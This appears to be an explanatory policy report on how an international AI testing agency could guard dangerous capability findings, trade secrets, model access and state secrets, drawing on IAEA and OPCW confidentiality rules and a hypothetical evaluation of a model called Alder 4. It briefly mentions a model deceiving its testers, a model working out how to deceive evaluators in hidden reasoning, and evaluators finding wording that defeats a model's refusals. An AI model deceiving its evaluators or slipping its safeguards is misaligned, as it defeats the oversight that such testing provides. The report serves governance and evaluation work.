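# How an International AI Agency Could Handle Hazardous and Proprietary Information

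## What sensitive information would an international AI agency hold?

An international AI agency would be a body set up by many states to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time) and tell governments which are dangerous. No such agency exists. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum that first met in July 2026 according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, but neither tests models. Governments that test models do so domestically. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists AI safety institutes or similar bodies in the UK, US, EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada.

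Their review also gives a fair idea of what an agency would do. Most of the proposals they read would require supervision of every model whose training compute, the number of calculations used to train it, exceeds some threshold. In the version they recommend, an international network of the national institutes would audit the model, the developer's information security and its governance, and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. The security audit alone would give the network a description of how each company protects its most valuable property. The number of companies covered is unsettled, because the main thresholds proposed for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of ten thousand.

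### The calls of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, joined the President of the European Commission in a statement published on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators (people or bodies outside the developer that test a model) "sufficient access to assess risks". They want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The statement does not cover how such an institution would protect the information it obtained.

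A day later, 21 countries had signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as absent. Since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, an agency made up of only the signatories would be asking companies for secrets that its members mostly could not compel them to share.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the second call on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risk "backed by independent and credible oversight" (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, AFP in The Express Tribune, 2026). His call leaves open whether a new agency would run the framework. But the framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (UN News in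 allAfrica, 2026), and someone would have to do that work. On 24 November, he told the Security Council that states need common methods to evaluate and verify risks (*UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, Xinhua, 2026).

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the year's General Assembly, up from three in 2017. However, the AFP report in The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the US and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the one-year deadline.

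The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are the obvious precedents for an inspectorate that keeps secrets. Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, run safeguards, a system of declarations, measurements and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The OPCW oversees the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of declared stocks, and they also visit commercial chemical plants, where they can see how private firms make their products.

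### Four kinds of secret

A *dangerous capability finding* is a test result showing that a model can help cause serious harm, together with the methods and transcripts behind it. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide people with no biology training through growing a dangerous virus. Publishing one sentence that states the result may do little harm and some good. But the transcript contains the instructions, so it is hazardous information, meaning true information whose spread would help someone cause serious harm. A leak would endanger people outside both the company and the agency, and nobody could undo it. How long the information stays dangerous depends on the subject. A software flaw is little use to attackers once users have installed the fix, while a method for growing a virus will probably still work in twenty years.

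Some of these findings contain no instructions for causing harm. The abilities that Scholefield and colleagues list for testing include cyber-offence and weapons acquisition, but also deception, persuasion and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself). A report that a model deceived its testers would embarrass the developer but be of very little use to a criminal.

*Proprietary information* covers trade secrets and other information whose value to a company depends on secrecy. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers should file with a national register: the model's size, the compute used to train it, the amount, type and origin of the training data, a rough description of the architecture, the hardware, and the results of the company's own tests. Developers would file before release and confirm or correct the entry twice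 a year, so the register would hold plans for unannounced products as well as a history of released ones.

The recipe for the training data is a good example of a secret in this class. A rival who had it could skip many expensive experiments. The company and its investors would bear the loss, and a court could at least order the rival to pay, though it couldn't make the rival's engineers forget the recipe. The recipe also loses its value quickly, perhaps within a year or two, as competitors find the same trick or the company moves on to a better one. One entry on the list by McKernon and colleagues is different: the description of the security that protects the model. It has little commercial value to a competitor, but a thief could use it for as long as the defences stay the same.

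*Access to models* is mainly a means of producing more information. The most limited form is an account, with a password or key, for a model that has not been released to the public. Evaluators may also need a version with the refusals and filters switched off, because they can learn little about a model's knowledge from its refusals. The fullest form of access is the model weights, the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who copies them run the model. A developer can close a stolen account in minutes, though the thief keeps any answers already obtained. It cannot shut down a model running from stolen weights, because the thief runs it on their own machines. If the weights are stolen, the company loses its product and the public loses whatever protection the filters gave. The weights lose commercial value as better models come out, but they may remain just as dangerous, since a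 model that can help build a weapon today can still do so in five years, on cheaper hardware.

States already restrict this kind of access. In June 2026, after a US export-control decision, Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had lost access abruptly because of a domestic US decision in which Europe had no say. If an agency requested accounts for evaluators from a dozen countries, a government might regard those accounts as exports.

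An agency would learn most *state secrets* by accident. An evaluator who visits a data centre may notice that a defence ministry rents part of it. A model under test may find a software flaw that an intelligence service already uses. Checking a model's answers about nuclear weapons requires knowing the correct answers, which are classified. A leak harms the state concerned and sometimes particular people, such as an informant. Some of the damage can be repaired, for example by moving a ministry's work to another data centre, but some cannot. State secrets also vary more than the other three kinds in how long they stay sensitive. A military timetable is worthless after the operation, while governments still classify weapon designs from the 1950s, especially those for warheads.

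### Why one rule cannot serve all four

The simplest rule would let the owner of information decide whether the agency may release it. This works well for proprietary information. If a company wants to publish the size of its model, nobody else has grounds to object, and the agency can stop guarding the number. The rule doesn't work for hazardous methods. A company may own the transcript that describes a method, and may even be happy to publish it to show how open it is, but the people whom the method could kill have not agreed to the risk, and no one can accept it on their behalf. The rule would also let a company block a warning that the public needs by claiming that the finding is confidential business information.

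Inspectorates and armies often rely on need to know, the rule that a person sees only the information their task requires. This rule applies better across the four kinds of information, but following it leads to contradictory answers about who should have access. When an evaluator finds that a new training method gives models a dangerous ability, other developers about to use that method most need to hear of it, but they are also the people from whom the tested company most wants to hide its file.

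Deleting information promptly has a similar weakness. This works well for accounts and weights, which the agency has no reason to keep once the tests are over. But if the agency also deletes the transcripts, it can no longer defend its verdict.

Two duties that conflict with secrecy in general underlie these difficulties. One is the duty to warn. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries can learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The September signatories want an institution that calls states together when a model crosses a threshold. Such a meeting would itself reveal a good deal. If the agency is known to be testing one company's model in March and summons its members in April, the diplomats attending can guess whose model crossed the threshold.

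The other duty is to show that the verdicts are sound, which the state of the science makes harder. Scholefield and colleagues describe model testing as immature. Rewording a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and the UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A company facing a pause, and the governments that had to enforce it, would therefore want to see the exact prompts and answers, which are often the hazardous part.

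Luca Righetti, a researcher whose work the same review discusses, adds that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti proposes tests that would persuade policymakers outright, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. The records of such a trial would be among the most dangerous documents an agency could hold. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe. The agency would then probably run fewer hazardous experiments itself but take in far more of each company's internal material.

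### One evaluation and its records

Suppose a company called Alder is training a model, Alder 4, in a country that belongs to the agency. The run passes the compute threshold, and Alder notifies the agency that it plans to release the model in ninety days. The agency picks six evaluators from five countries. Alder gives them accounts and, for the biology and cyber tests, a version with the refusals switched off. They may also work with the weights for five days, on Alder's premises and machines. The host government sends an observer because some of the biology questions come close to classified work.

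Testing takes five weeks. The evaluators run automated questions, have specialists probe the model by hand, and let it act on a copy of a company network. In a small trial, volunteers with no laboratory training plan a harmless procedure that resembles one step in growing a dangerous virus, half of them with help from the unfiltered version of the model. That half produces much better plans. A specialist then finds a prompt that gets the same help from the version Alder plans to sell. In the network test, the model finds a previously unknown flaw in software that many water utilities use. On the third day at Alder's premises, an evaluator sees on a scheduling screen that a defence ministry has booked a quarter of the computers.

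In week eight, the agency sends Alder a draft report. Alder disputes the biology result, submits its own tests, and changes the model so that the wording no longer works. The evaluators try again and confirm the fix. In week ten, the agency sends the full report to a few officials and a summary to all member states, and publishes one paragraph saying that Alder 4 may go on sale with the fix in place.

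| Stage | Record | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Alder's filing: release date, size, compute, data, architecture, security | Proprietary information; the security part would also help a thief |
| Preparation | Evaluators' names, nationalities and declarations of interest | Personal data, and a list of people worth bribing or hacking |
| Preparation | Access agreement and test plan | Proprietary information; what the agency will look for |
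| Preparation | Passwords and keys for both versions of the model | Access to models |
| Testing | Question bank and marking guide | Hazardous information in the model answers, some of it perhaps classified |
| Testing | Transcripts and scores | Dangerous capability findings; proprietary information about how the model works |
| Testing | Volunteers' plans and personal details | Dangerous capability findings; personal data |
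| Testing | The form of words that defeats the refusals | Hazardous information, at least until the repair |
| Testing | Description of the flaw in the water utilities' software | Hazardous information until users install a fix; possibly a state secret |
| Testing | Logs of who ran which test and when | Clues to what the evaluators found worth repeating |
| Site visit | Notes and measurements from work with the weights | Proprietary information; the defence ministry's booking, a state secret |
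| Reporting | Draft report, Alder's reply and its internal tests | Dangerous capability findings and proprietary information together |
| Reporting | Results of the second round of tests | Dangerous capability findings; evidence that the repair works |
| Reporting | Letters to the software maker and the host government | Hazardous information; possibly state secrets |
| Reporting | Full report, summary for member states, public paragraph | The same findings at three levels of detail |
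| Closing | Archive, backups and a record of deletions | Whatever the agency decided to keep |

Several of these records are hard to place in a single category. A page of transcript may contain a question the agency wants to reuse on the next model, an answer that would help someone poison people, and traces of how Alder trained the model to reason. The agency can black out the answer to protect the public or the traces of training to protect Alder's secret, but either redaction alone leaves the other material visible.

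Others also hold copies of some of this information. Unless the two sides have arranged otherwise, Alder's servers record every question the evaluators send, so the company ends the ten weeks with most of the question bank. The host government's observer has notes. The software maker has the description of the flaw, which is probably the item on the list most immediately useful to an attacker during the weeks it takes the company's engineers to write a fix and the utilities to install it. During those weeks, the agency has to decide whether to warn the other member states, and each warning creates another copy of the description.

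## How does the IAEA protect what its inspectors learn?

IAEA inspectors have measured other countries' nuclear material for about sixty years, and states have tightened the agency's secrecy rules as they gave inspectors more access. An AI agency could copy several of these rules almost unchanged, but others work only because nuclear inspectors mostly count material. AI evaluators have to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities and record the results, so they produce dangerous information as well as receiving secrets.

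### The duty on staff

The oldest rule is in the agency's Statute, in force since July 1957 and reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Article VII.F bars the Director General and the staff, including guards, from taking instructions from anyone outside the agency and from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. In return, member states promise not to try to influence them. The article does not define confidential information or set a penalty for disclosing it.

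An AI agency could adopt this wording, but it would have to add that its own discoveries are confidential too. Article VII.F is about secrets that staff come across in their work, and most of these belonged to somebody before the inspector arrived. In the imaginary evaluation of Alder 4, nobody owned or knew the prompt that defeated the model's refusals until a specialist found it.

IAEA inspectors are officials of the agency. An AI agency that borrowed evaluators from national institutes would face a further difficulty, because after ten weeks the evaluators would return to employers who would want to know what they had seen.

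### Asking for the minimum

The agency also signs a safeguards agreement with each state it inspects. At the end of June 2025, 191 states had one in force, according to the IAEA's yearly report to its member states, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Most of the agreements follow a 1972 model text, which is in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Under this text, the agency must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and may require only the minimum information it needs to do its job.

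The minimum can be small because the question is narrow. For each part of a plant, the agency's technical conclusion is a figure called *material unaccounted for*, the difference between the stock in the books and the stock that a new measurement finds:

material unaccounted for = (last measured stock + additions − removals) − stock measured now

Suppose a fuel plant had 500 kg of uranium at its last stocktaking and has since received 120 kg and shipped 100 kg. Its books show 520 kg. If the new measurement finds 519.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. The agency reports that figure with its limits of accuracy, and if the measurements could be wrong by half a kilogram, the gap is probably measurement error. Inspectors need weights, chemical results and shipping records for this calculation, but not knowledge of how the plant makes better fuel than its rivals.

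AI evaluators have no comparable calculation. If a model fails to help with a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the right way to ask. They usually respond by trying harder with more access, so nobody can set the minimum access needed in advance. The agency's 1960s rules, in the same NPT Briefing Book chapter, also forbid inspectors to operate a plant or direct its staff to carry out a particular operation, whereas an evaluator's job is largely to operate the model, often in ways its maker never intended.

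The nearest AI equivalent to nuclear accounting would be checking how much compute a company had used in training. An agency could probably do this with a short list of figures. When testing a model's abilities, it could keep the information it collected to a minimum only by agreeing on a test plan with the company and renegotiating whenever a result raised a new question.

### Telling the Board and nobody else

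Under the 1972 text, the agency may pass what it learns to its Board of Governors (the 35 member states that direct its work) and to staff who need it for their duties, but only as far as safeguards require. It may not tell any other state, organisation or person. It may publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. The 1960s rules let the Board publish a summarised list of safeguarded items without asking those states, so the 1972 text gave governments more control over what outsiders could read.

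Companies would want any AI agreement to include the ban on passing files to other governments, since some of those governments support competing developers. The consent rule would let Alder's government block a public warning, just as a veto for owners would let Alder block one. The IAEA has an exception for grave cases. Its Statute requires it to notify the UN Security Council if its work raises a question of international peace and security, even if the inspected state objects. But telling the IAEA's Board already means telling 35 governments, which matters much more for a method for growing a virus than for a quantity of uranium.

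### Managed access

After 1991, when a secret nuclear programme came to light in Iraq, states accepted that counting declared material was not enough. In 1996 the Board set up Committee 24 to negotiate an Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol describes its nuclear research, including work that involves no nuclear material, gives the agency a map of each site and a description of every building on it, and sends general plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site for another inspection. By the end of 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force and another 12 had signed one.

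The protocol made inspectors' work more like an AI evaluator's, because they were now looking for things that nobody had declared. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) follows the talks through the committee's records. Germany objected that it is impossible in practice to determine the absence of something. IAEA staff replied that this should be possible at a specific location, though not for a whole country. The final text requires inspectors only to provide "credible assurance" of absence, a phrase that would also suit an AI agency.

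Article 7 gives states *managed access*, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets but still let inspectors answer their question. A state might cover equipment, for example. The agency's first draft of the protocol had no such article. South Africa asked for one in December 1995, and by the following summer other governments were proposing more reasons for limiting a visit. Australia proposed "national security", Mexico "confidential or restricted" information and Germany "classified" information. The Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it liked as classified. The committee left out all these terms and settled on three grounds: preventing the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons, meeting safety or physical protection requirements, and protecting proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

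The first of those grounds came from Germany, which wanted to protect the design of centrifuges for enriching uranium. It told the committee that a late-1950s agreement among the US, the UK, the Netherlands and Germany to classify centrifuge technology had been one of the most effective measures ever taken against the spread of nuclear weapons. Article 7 therefore already covers hazardous information, by keeping it from the inspectors.

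The article also divides decisions between the state and the agency. As Rosenthal and colleagues read the record, the state alone decides which items are, for example, commercially sensitive, while the agency alone decides which activities it needs to carry out, and managed access may not prevent them. Greece wanted the text to state the second point outright, but the chairman thought this unnecessary because everybody already understood it. The negotiators did not settle how the two sides are to agree on limits when inspectors have given only two hours' notice. Access was quick in the agency's field trials, though. Inspectors who asked for short-notice access to a place on a site got it within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases.

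This division of the decision is probably the most useful thing an AI agency could borrow. Alder would identify the trade secrets in its code, and the agency would decide whether it could reach a verdict without them. A closed list of grounds for withholding information is just as important, because a company would otherwise withhold nearly everything as "confidential".

Covering things up works less well for AI models than for centrifuges, though. An inspector can collect dust from the floor near a shrouded centrifuge and learn what the plant has been enriching without seeing the design. With a model, the evidence and the secret are often the same text. If Alder hides the model's written reasoning to protect its training methods, the evaluators may miss the passage in which the model works out how to deceive them. Nor can a cover stop evaluators from seeing a dangerous method that their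 own questions have just drawn out.

### Sending data home

Article 14 requires a state to permit and protect inspectors' communications with headquarters, including automatic transmissions from the agency's cameras, seals and measuring devices. The agency may use satellite links that the state does not run. In return, the agency must take due account of proprietary information and of designs the state considers especially sensitive. According to the IAEA report, the agency had about 55,600 pieces of safeguards equipment on its register in mid-2025, in use at its headquarters and in 59 states, and its cameras, seals and monitors worked more than 99.9% of the time.

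An AI agency would want a similar right, because otherwise a host government could cut evaluators off if they found something embarrassing. But a live feed of a model's answers during a biology test would copy hazardous information to a second location, whereas pictures from a camera over a storage pond normally show no activity. The agency might do better to transmit only the scores and leave the answers on the company's machines.

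### The regime of 1997

Under Article 15, the agency must keep "a stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

The negotiators wrote these secrecy rules alongside the protocol. The most detailed public account comes from Iran, an interested party, in a letter the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Committee 24 drafted the protocol on the assumption that the Board would adopt the secrecy rules first or at the same time. The committee agreed on a first paper, GOV/2897, which the Board generally endorsed in March 1997, two months before approving the protocol. The Board then asked for more detail. The agency's staff circulated a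 draft in October, a group of experts led by Steven McIntosh of Australia reviewed it on 6 November, and the Board adopted the result as GOV/2959.

States wanted stronger confidentiality rules because they were about to give the IAEA much more information, not because of a scandal. Rosenthal and colleagues, whose work the US Department of Energy funded, knew of no case in which the agency had broken its earlier promise of confidentiality, although Iran has complained of leaks since 2005. An AI agency would also do well to set its secrecy rules before requesting sensitive information, since a company asked for its model weights without such rules would have good reason to refuse.

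According to the IAEA letter, a state may ask the agency to classify a document as safeguards confidential, and the agency may then never declassify it without that state's consent. Alder's data recipe would not need to be protected indefinitely. A dangerous method would need more protection than this rule gives, because one state's consent would be enough to release it.

The right also belongs to governments rather than companies. The IAEA protects a company's secrets through the state that signed the agreement, which works as long as the company and the state want the same thing. An AI developer in dispute with its own government, over export controls for example, would probably want a right of its own.

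The agency's staff are still bound by confidentiality rules after they leave. The staff regulations forbid them to share unpublished information they learned through their jobs, to use it for private advantage, or to publish anything based on it without the Director General's written approval. When they leave, staff must affirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents and promise never to reveal what they know.

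The weak point is enforcement, because an agency can't dismiss someone who has already left. Iran's letter accuses a former senior official of breaking the rule. Enforcement would be even harder with AI evaluators, whose best job offers after a few years at the agency would probably come from Alder's competitors. An evaluator who had learned at the agency that a certain training method fails could steer a new employer away from it without technically breaking the rule. An AI agency might need a waiting period between jobs, and would have to pay for it.

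### What stays on the premises

The strongest protection in the nuclear system is to keep sensitive information on the state's own premises. If a state considers some design information particularly sensitive, it can ask the IAEA to examine it there. The state doesn't have to send a copy to Vienna, provided the IAEA can easily return to examine the information again.

Evaluators could work with model weights in the same way, as they did for five days at Alder. The rule may even suit weights better than drawings, because an engineer who studies a centrifuge design for a day will remember the main points, while nobody can memorise hundreds of billions of numbers. It may be less suited to a training recipe, since the important part may fit on one page. To meet the condition about returning, Alder would have to keep the tested version, because companies keep adjusting their models, whereas a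 drawing in a safe stays the same. The agency could hold a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights, to check on its next visit that it was looking at the same model.

The state can also reject individual inspectors. Under the 1972 text, the agency needs the state's consent for each inspector. The state may object when the agency proposes someone or at any later time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The protocol made the procedure faster by treating an inspector as accepted unless the state objects within three months. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) lists the designation of inspectors among the responsibilities that the state and the agency share.

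A state can use its right to refuse inspectors to keep out suspected spies, but also to remove inspectors who know where to look. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, and the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, publicly condemned the decision. Replacements take time to train. The agency's introductory course lasts six months, and 11 new inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025.

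The shortage would be worse in AI, where few people can judge whether a model's advice on growing viruses is any good. Alder could fairly reject someone who used to work for a competitor. But if it could reject people without giving reasons, it could choose its examiners by elimination. A limit of perhaps two refusals per evaluation would still let it reject examiners with real conflicts of interest.

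### What travels, and who sees it

Most information does leave the state. Since 2017, governments have been able to send it through the State Declarations Portal, a secure website that accepts accounting reports, protocol declarations and questionnaires about plant design. By the end of June 2025, 127 states, the European Commission and the joint inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina were using it. The portal also logs every exchange, which helps new staff understand old files but would be valuable to an intruder.

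The IAEA's safeguards department in Vienna runs its own information security. Staff classify the material and see only what they need to know. The more highly classified files are kept on a network with no connection to the internet. The department trains its staff in security and tests whether the training has worked. It says it faces a growing number of criminal and targeted attempts to break into its systems. It has introduced a chatbot that runs offline on its own machines, so inspectors' questions never reach an outside AI company. The IAEA's report does not give the number of break-ins, so outsiders can judge the defences only by their design.

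An AI agency could copy all of this for company filings and written reports. An isolated network is less convenient for running tests, because testers need some kind of connection to reach a model that only its developer hosts.

IAEA inspectors take small samples of nuclear material and wipe surfaces to pick up traces of undeclared work. The agency analyses these samples at its own laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria, and through a network that includes 26 qualified laboratories at the European Commission and in 13 countries, among them China, Russia and the United States. Samples travel under code numbers, so a laboratory can measure uranium without knowing whose it is. The agency regularly runs comparison exercises to check that the laboratories' results agree. In Rokkasho, Japan, it jointly runs a laboratory on the inspected site, so samples collected there need not leave.

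An AI agency could send transcripts out for marking in the same way, removing the company's name and giving each transcript to specialists in two or three countries. Comparing their marks would show how reliable the marking was, which the agency badly needs to know. Removing the name would hide the source less well than it does for samples, however, because frequent users can often recognise a model by its style. Transcripts are also far more dangerous to share. A few specks of uranium dust wouldn't help anyone build a bomb, but anyone at the laboratory could use a page of good instructions. Code numbers would protect Alder's reputation but not the public, so the hazardous parts would need on-site marking, as at Rokkasho.

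### Conclusions without published evidence

This secrecy means that outsiders can check very little of the agency's work. Every year the agency reports its conclusions to the Board in a Safeguards Implementation Report. The cover of *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (IAEA, 2015) is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only". In June 2025 the Board released two parts of the report for 2024: the overall statement and a background text with a summary. The full report also has figures on the facilities under safeguards, the amount of inspection and its cost.

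Even the full reports contain few results about the protocol for particular countries. Rosenthal and colleagues describe the report for 2007, when 82 states had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol. For 47 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For the other 35, it reached that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was anything undeclared. To reach the stronger conclusion, the agency weighs a state's declarations, its own inspections and everything else it knows, but the report gives only a one-sentence result.

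During the protocol talks, Argentina asked for the analysis behind the agency's conclusions. The agency's staff answered that they did not normally report detailed inspection results, even to the inspected state, unless they had found a discrepancy. The final text entitles a state to be told what the agency did, how it resolved any questions it had raised, and what it concluded, but does not mention the analysis.

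For years outsiders could not read the disclosure policy either, because the agency had set it out in the two unpublished Board papers of 1997. Parts of them became public when Iran quoted them in its 2021 letter.

One argument against this practice is that a finding of "no indication" of undeclared activity is only as reliable as the search behind it, and outsiders can't tell whether the search was thorough without knowing which places the inspectors visited and which leads they dropped. This is a bigger problem for small countries. The United States can check a finding against its own satellite images and intelligence, but a small country has to trust it, even though it may have given up the option of nuclear weapons partly because it relied on such findings.

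The IAEA's most direct reason for not publishing more is that its agreements forbid it. In the 1997 regime, as quoted in the IAEA letter, the agency acknowledges that spreading knowledge has been one of its fundamental activities from the beginning, but accepts that states may limit this "for safety or proprietary reasons". The legal restriction has a practical basis, because states would declare less if they expected their declarations to be published. Details of a site can also help someone attack it. A report by the IAEA (2026) records attacks by Israel and the United States on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025.

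The agency has also tried to be open about its methods while keeping the evidence confidential. When member states questioned how it decides where to concentrate its inspections, it gave the Board a supplementary document in 2014, and it has since consulted 25 Board members about a revised procedure. Internal committees review the evaluation of each state, and special teams re-examine a selection of these evaluations every year. These reviews are real checks, but agency staff carry them all out.

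Some governments think the agency already publishes too much. Iran argues that the Board needs Iran's consent to release reports about it, and that these reports contain far more than the summaries its agreement allows. The Board still releases them, most recently on 10 June 2026, when it released the one on the attacks.

The agency has good reasons to withhold plant layouts and production figures. Those reasons are much weaker for withholding how much it inspects each country, and they don't apply to the disclosure policy, because a policy contains no state's secrets.

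An AI agency that published as little as the IAEA does would be harder to believe. Two competent laboratories that measure the same uranium will get nearly the same answer, so people can trust the method even when they can't see a particular sample. AI evaluations may be less consistent, because a model's score can depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The agency could make up for some of this by publishing its secrecy rules, its general methods and the hours it spent on each model. It could also run its less dangerous tests on an older model whose weights anyone can download, and publish the questions and results so that outside researchers could try to reproduce the scores.

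## How does the OPCW protect company and state secrets?

OPCW inspectors visit ordinary factories that make dyes, pesticides or plastics and compete with one another. These firms have no weapons, yet they must open their plants and records to foreign inspectors. Nuclear plants, by contrast, usually have close ties to a government, even when a company owns them. AI developers would be in much the same position as the chemical firms, so the chemical rules are a closer model than the nuclear ones for an agency's dealings with companies.

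### The Confidentiality Annex

The Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators put the OPCW's secrecy rules in the treaty itself, in the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, whereas the IAEA's member states left most of theirs to later Board papers. The annex has four parts and covers both military and civilian sites.

Under Part A, the organisation may require only the minimum information it needs, and must specify that information as precisely as possible. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so, or if the Director-General judges that a leak could damage that state or the working of the treaty. As far as possible, staff must store records in a form that does not identify the plant. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. The Director-General has primary responsibility for all this and must report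 on it, including any losses or breaches, to the member states every year.

Part B covers staff, and requires each job description to specify what confidential information the job requires. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. Staff also sign personal secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex's general ban on disclosure has no end date, so an inspector who discloses confidential information in the sixth year after leaving apparently breaks the treaty's rule but not the agreement. Five years would be long enough to protect Alder's training recipe but far too short to protect a method of growing a virus.

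Inspectors may not record information unrelated to compliance. Under this rule, the evaluator who saw the defence ministry's booking on Alder's scheduling screen could not have put it in the notes. Relevance is harder to judge with AI, though, because an odd entry in a training log may seem irrelevant until the model does something that the entry would explain.

Part C lets a state take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect secrets during an inspection, provided it still demonstrates compliance with the treaty. Part D covers breaches of confidentiality.

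### Three levels of sensitivity

The details are in a separate policy, which member states adopted in 1997. The current text is a revision by the OPCW (2017). It has three levels of classification:

| Level | What unauthorised disclosure would do | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Be prejudicial to the treaty, or to the interests of a state, a firm or a person | General reports on verification; routine confidential letters |
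| OPCW Protected | Possibly cause them substantial damage | Unpublished details of production processes; inspection plans and reports |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Cause serious damage, for example to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis; process diagrams; lists of customers and the quantities they bought |

The policy does not define the difference between "substantial" and "serious" damage, so staff have to rely largely on the examples. According to the OPCW's handbook on declarations (2008), the state that sends a company's yearly declaration makes the final decision on which of the three levels it gets and how it is delivered. In Britain, the form for declaring chemical production has a box for the level, according to UK government guidance (2025). The state's choice of level applies only to the data on the form, and information from an inspection may get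 a higher level.

If an inspection reveals sensitive information that nobody has classified, the inspectors must treat it as Highly Protected. A classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit, and the OPCW needs the state's written consent to declassify the information.

All three tests cover harm to states, firms, individuals or the treaty, but not to the public at large. A recipe for a nerve agent would still qualify as confidential because spreading it would damage the treaty's purpose, and the OPCW left the structure of the agent used in Salisbury in 2018 out of its public summary. An AI agency would do better to include public harm in its tests, because most of its dangerous findings would not be covered by a weapons treaty. It could adopt unchanged the OPCW's rule that a state may not use the confidential label to conceal a violation.

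### Who may see what

A document's classification level determines how carefully staff guard it, but staff may read it only if they need to know its contents, whatever their rank. For Highly Protected material, they also need written authorisation case by case. The OPCW logs each person who opens a confidential file, with the date and time. Anyone who wants to copy a Highly Protected document normally needs a senior colleague's consent, and each copy gets a number.

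Governments have much wider access. The policy treats every member state as needing to know what the others have declared, whatever its classification level, because members are supposed to satisfy themselves that everyone is complying. A British company's declaration can therefore reach the governments of 192 other countries, some of which have competing chemical industries. The IAEA does not share one state's declarations with the others in this way.

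Chemical firms can accept this partly because many of the figures they declare are coarse. Plants that make no listed chemicals, for example, declare their output as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. An AI agency could also use ranges for training compute. All members might learn that Alder 4 had passed a certain threshold, while only the evaluators saw the exact number and the training recipe.

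To protect information in transit, the OPCW also runs a secure electronic exchange for member states. Only 69 of them had registered by April 2026, with 137 active users between them (OPCW, 2026). The other two-thirds of the membership have to use other means.

### Releasing information

In the policy, "release" means giving information to anyone outside the organisation and its members' governments. The Director-General may publish general information about the treaty's work, facts about the organisation, and unclassified information about a state that has asked for or agreed to publication. Requests for anything else go to the 41-state Executive Council or to the Conference of all members. Unclassified papers, which staff have marked "OPCW Official" since 2024, are therefore not automatically public.

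Before the OPCW releases confidential information, the Director-General prepares a proposal, removes what the recipient does not need, and asks the state concerned for written consent. The state is not allowed to refuse in order to avoid its obligations. However, the policy has no procedure for deciding whether a state is refusing for that reason, so a determined government could probably delay a release for a long time.

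The proposal can also limit the recipient's access. The OPCW may lend a document for the length of a meeting, require its destruction by a certain date, or only show it on a screen. An AI agency briefing diplomats on a dangerous capability finding could show it on a screen to avoid leaving copies in dozens of embassies, although this would not stop someone from remembering a short prompt.

### An inspection from phone call to report

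The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for plant operators, describes what happens when inspectors come. The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules, roughly by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry uses them. Suppose a British company called Birch makes 60 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical used in inks and in making mustard gas. Birch's plant is open to inspection because it makes more than the threshold of ten tonnes a year. Inspectors have visited British plants in this group every three or four years on average.

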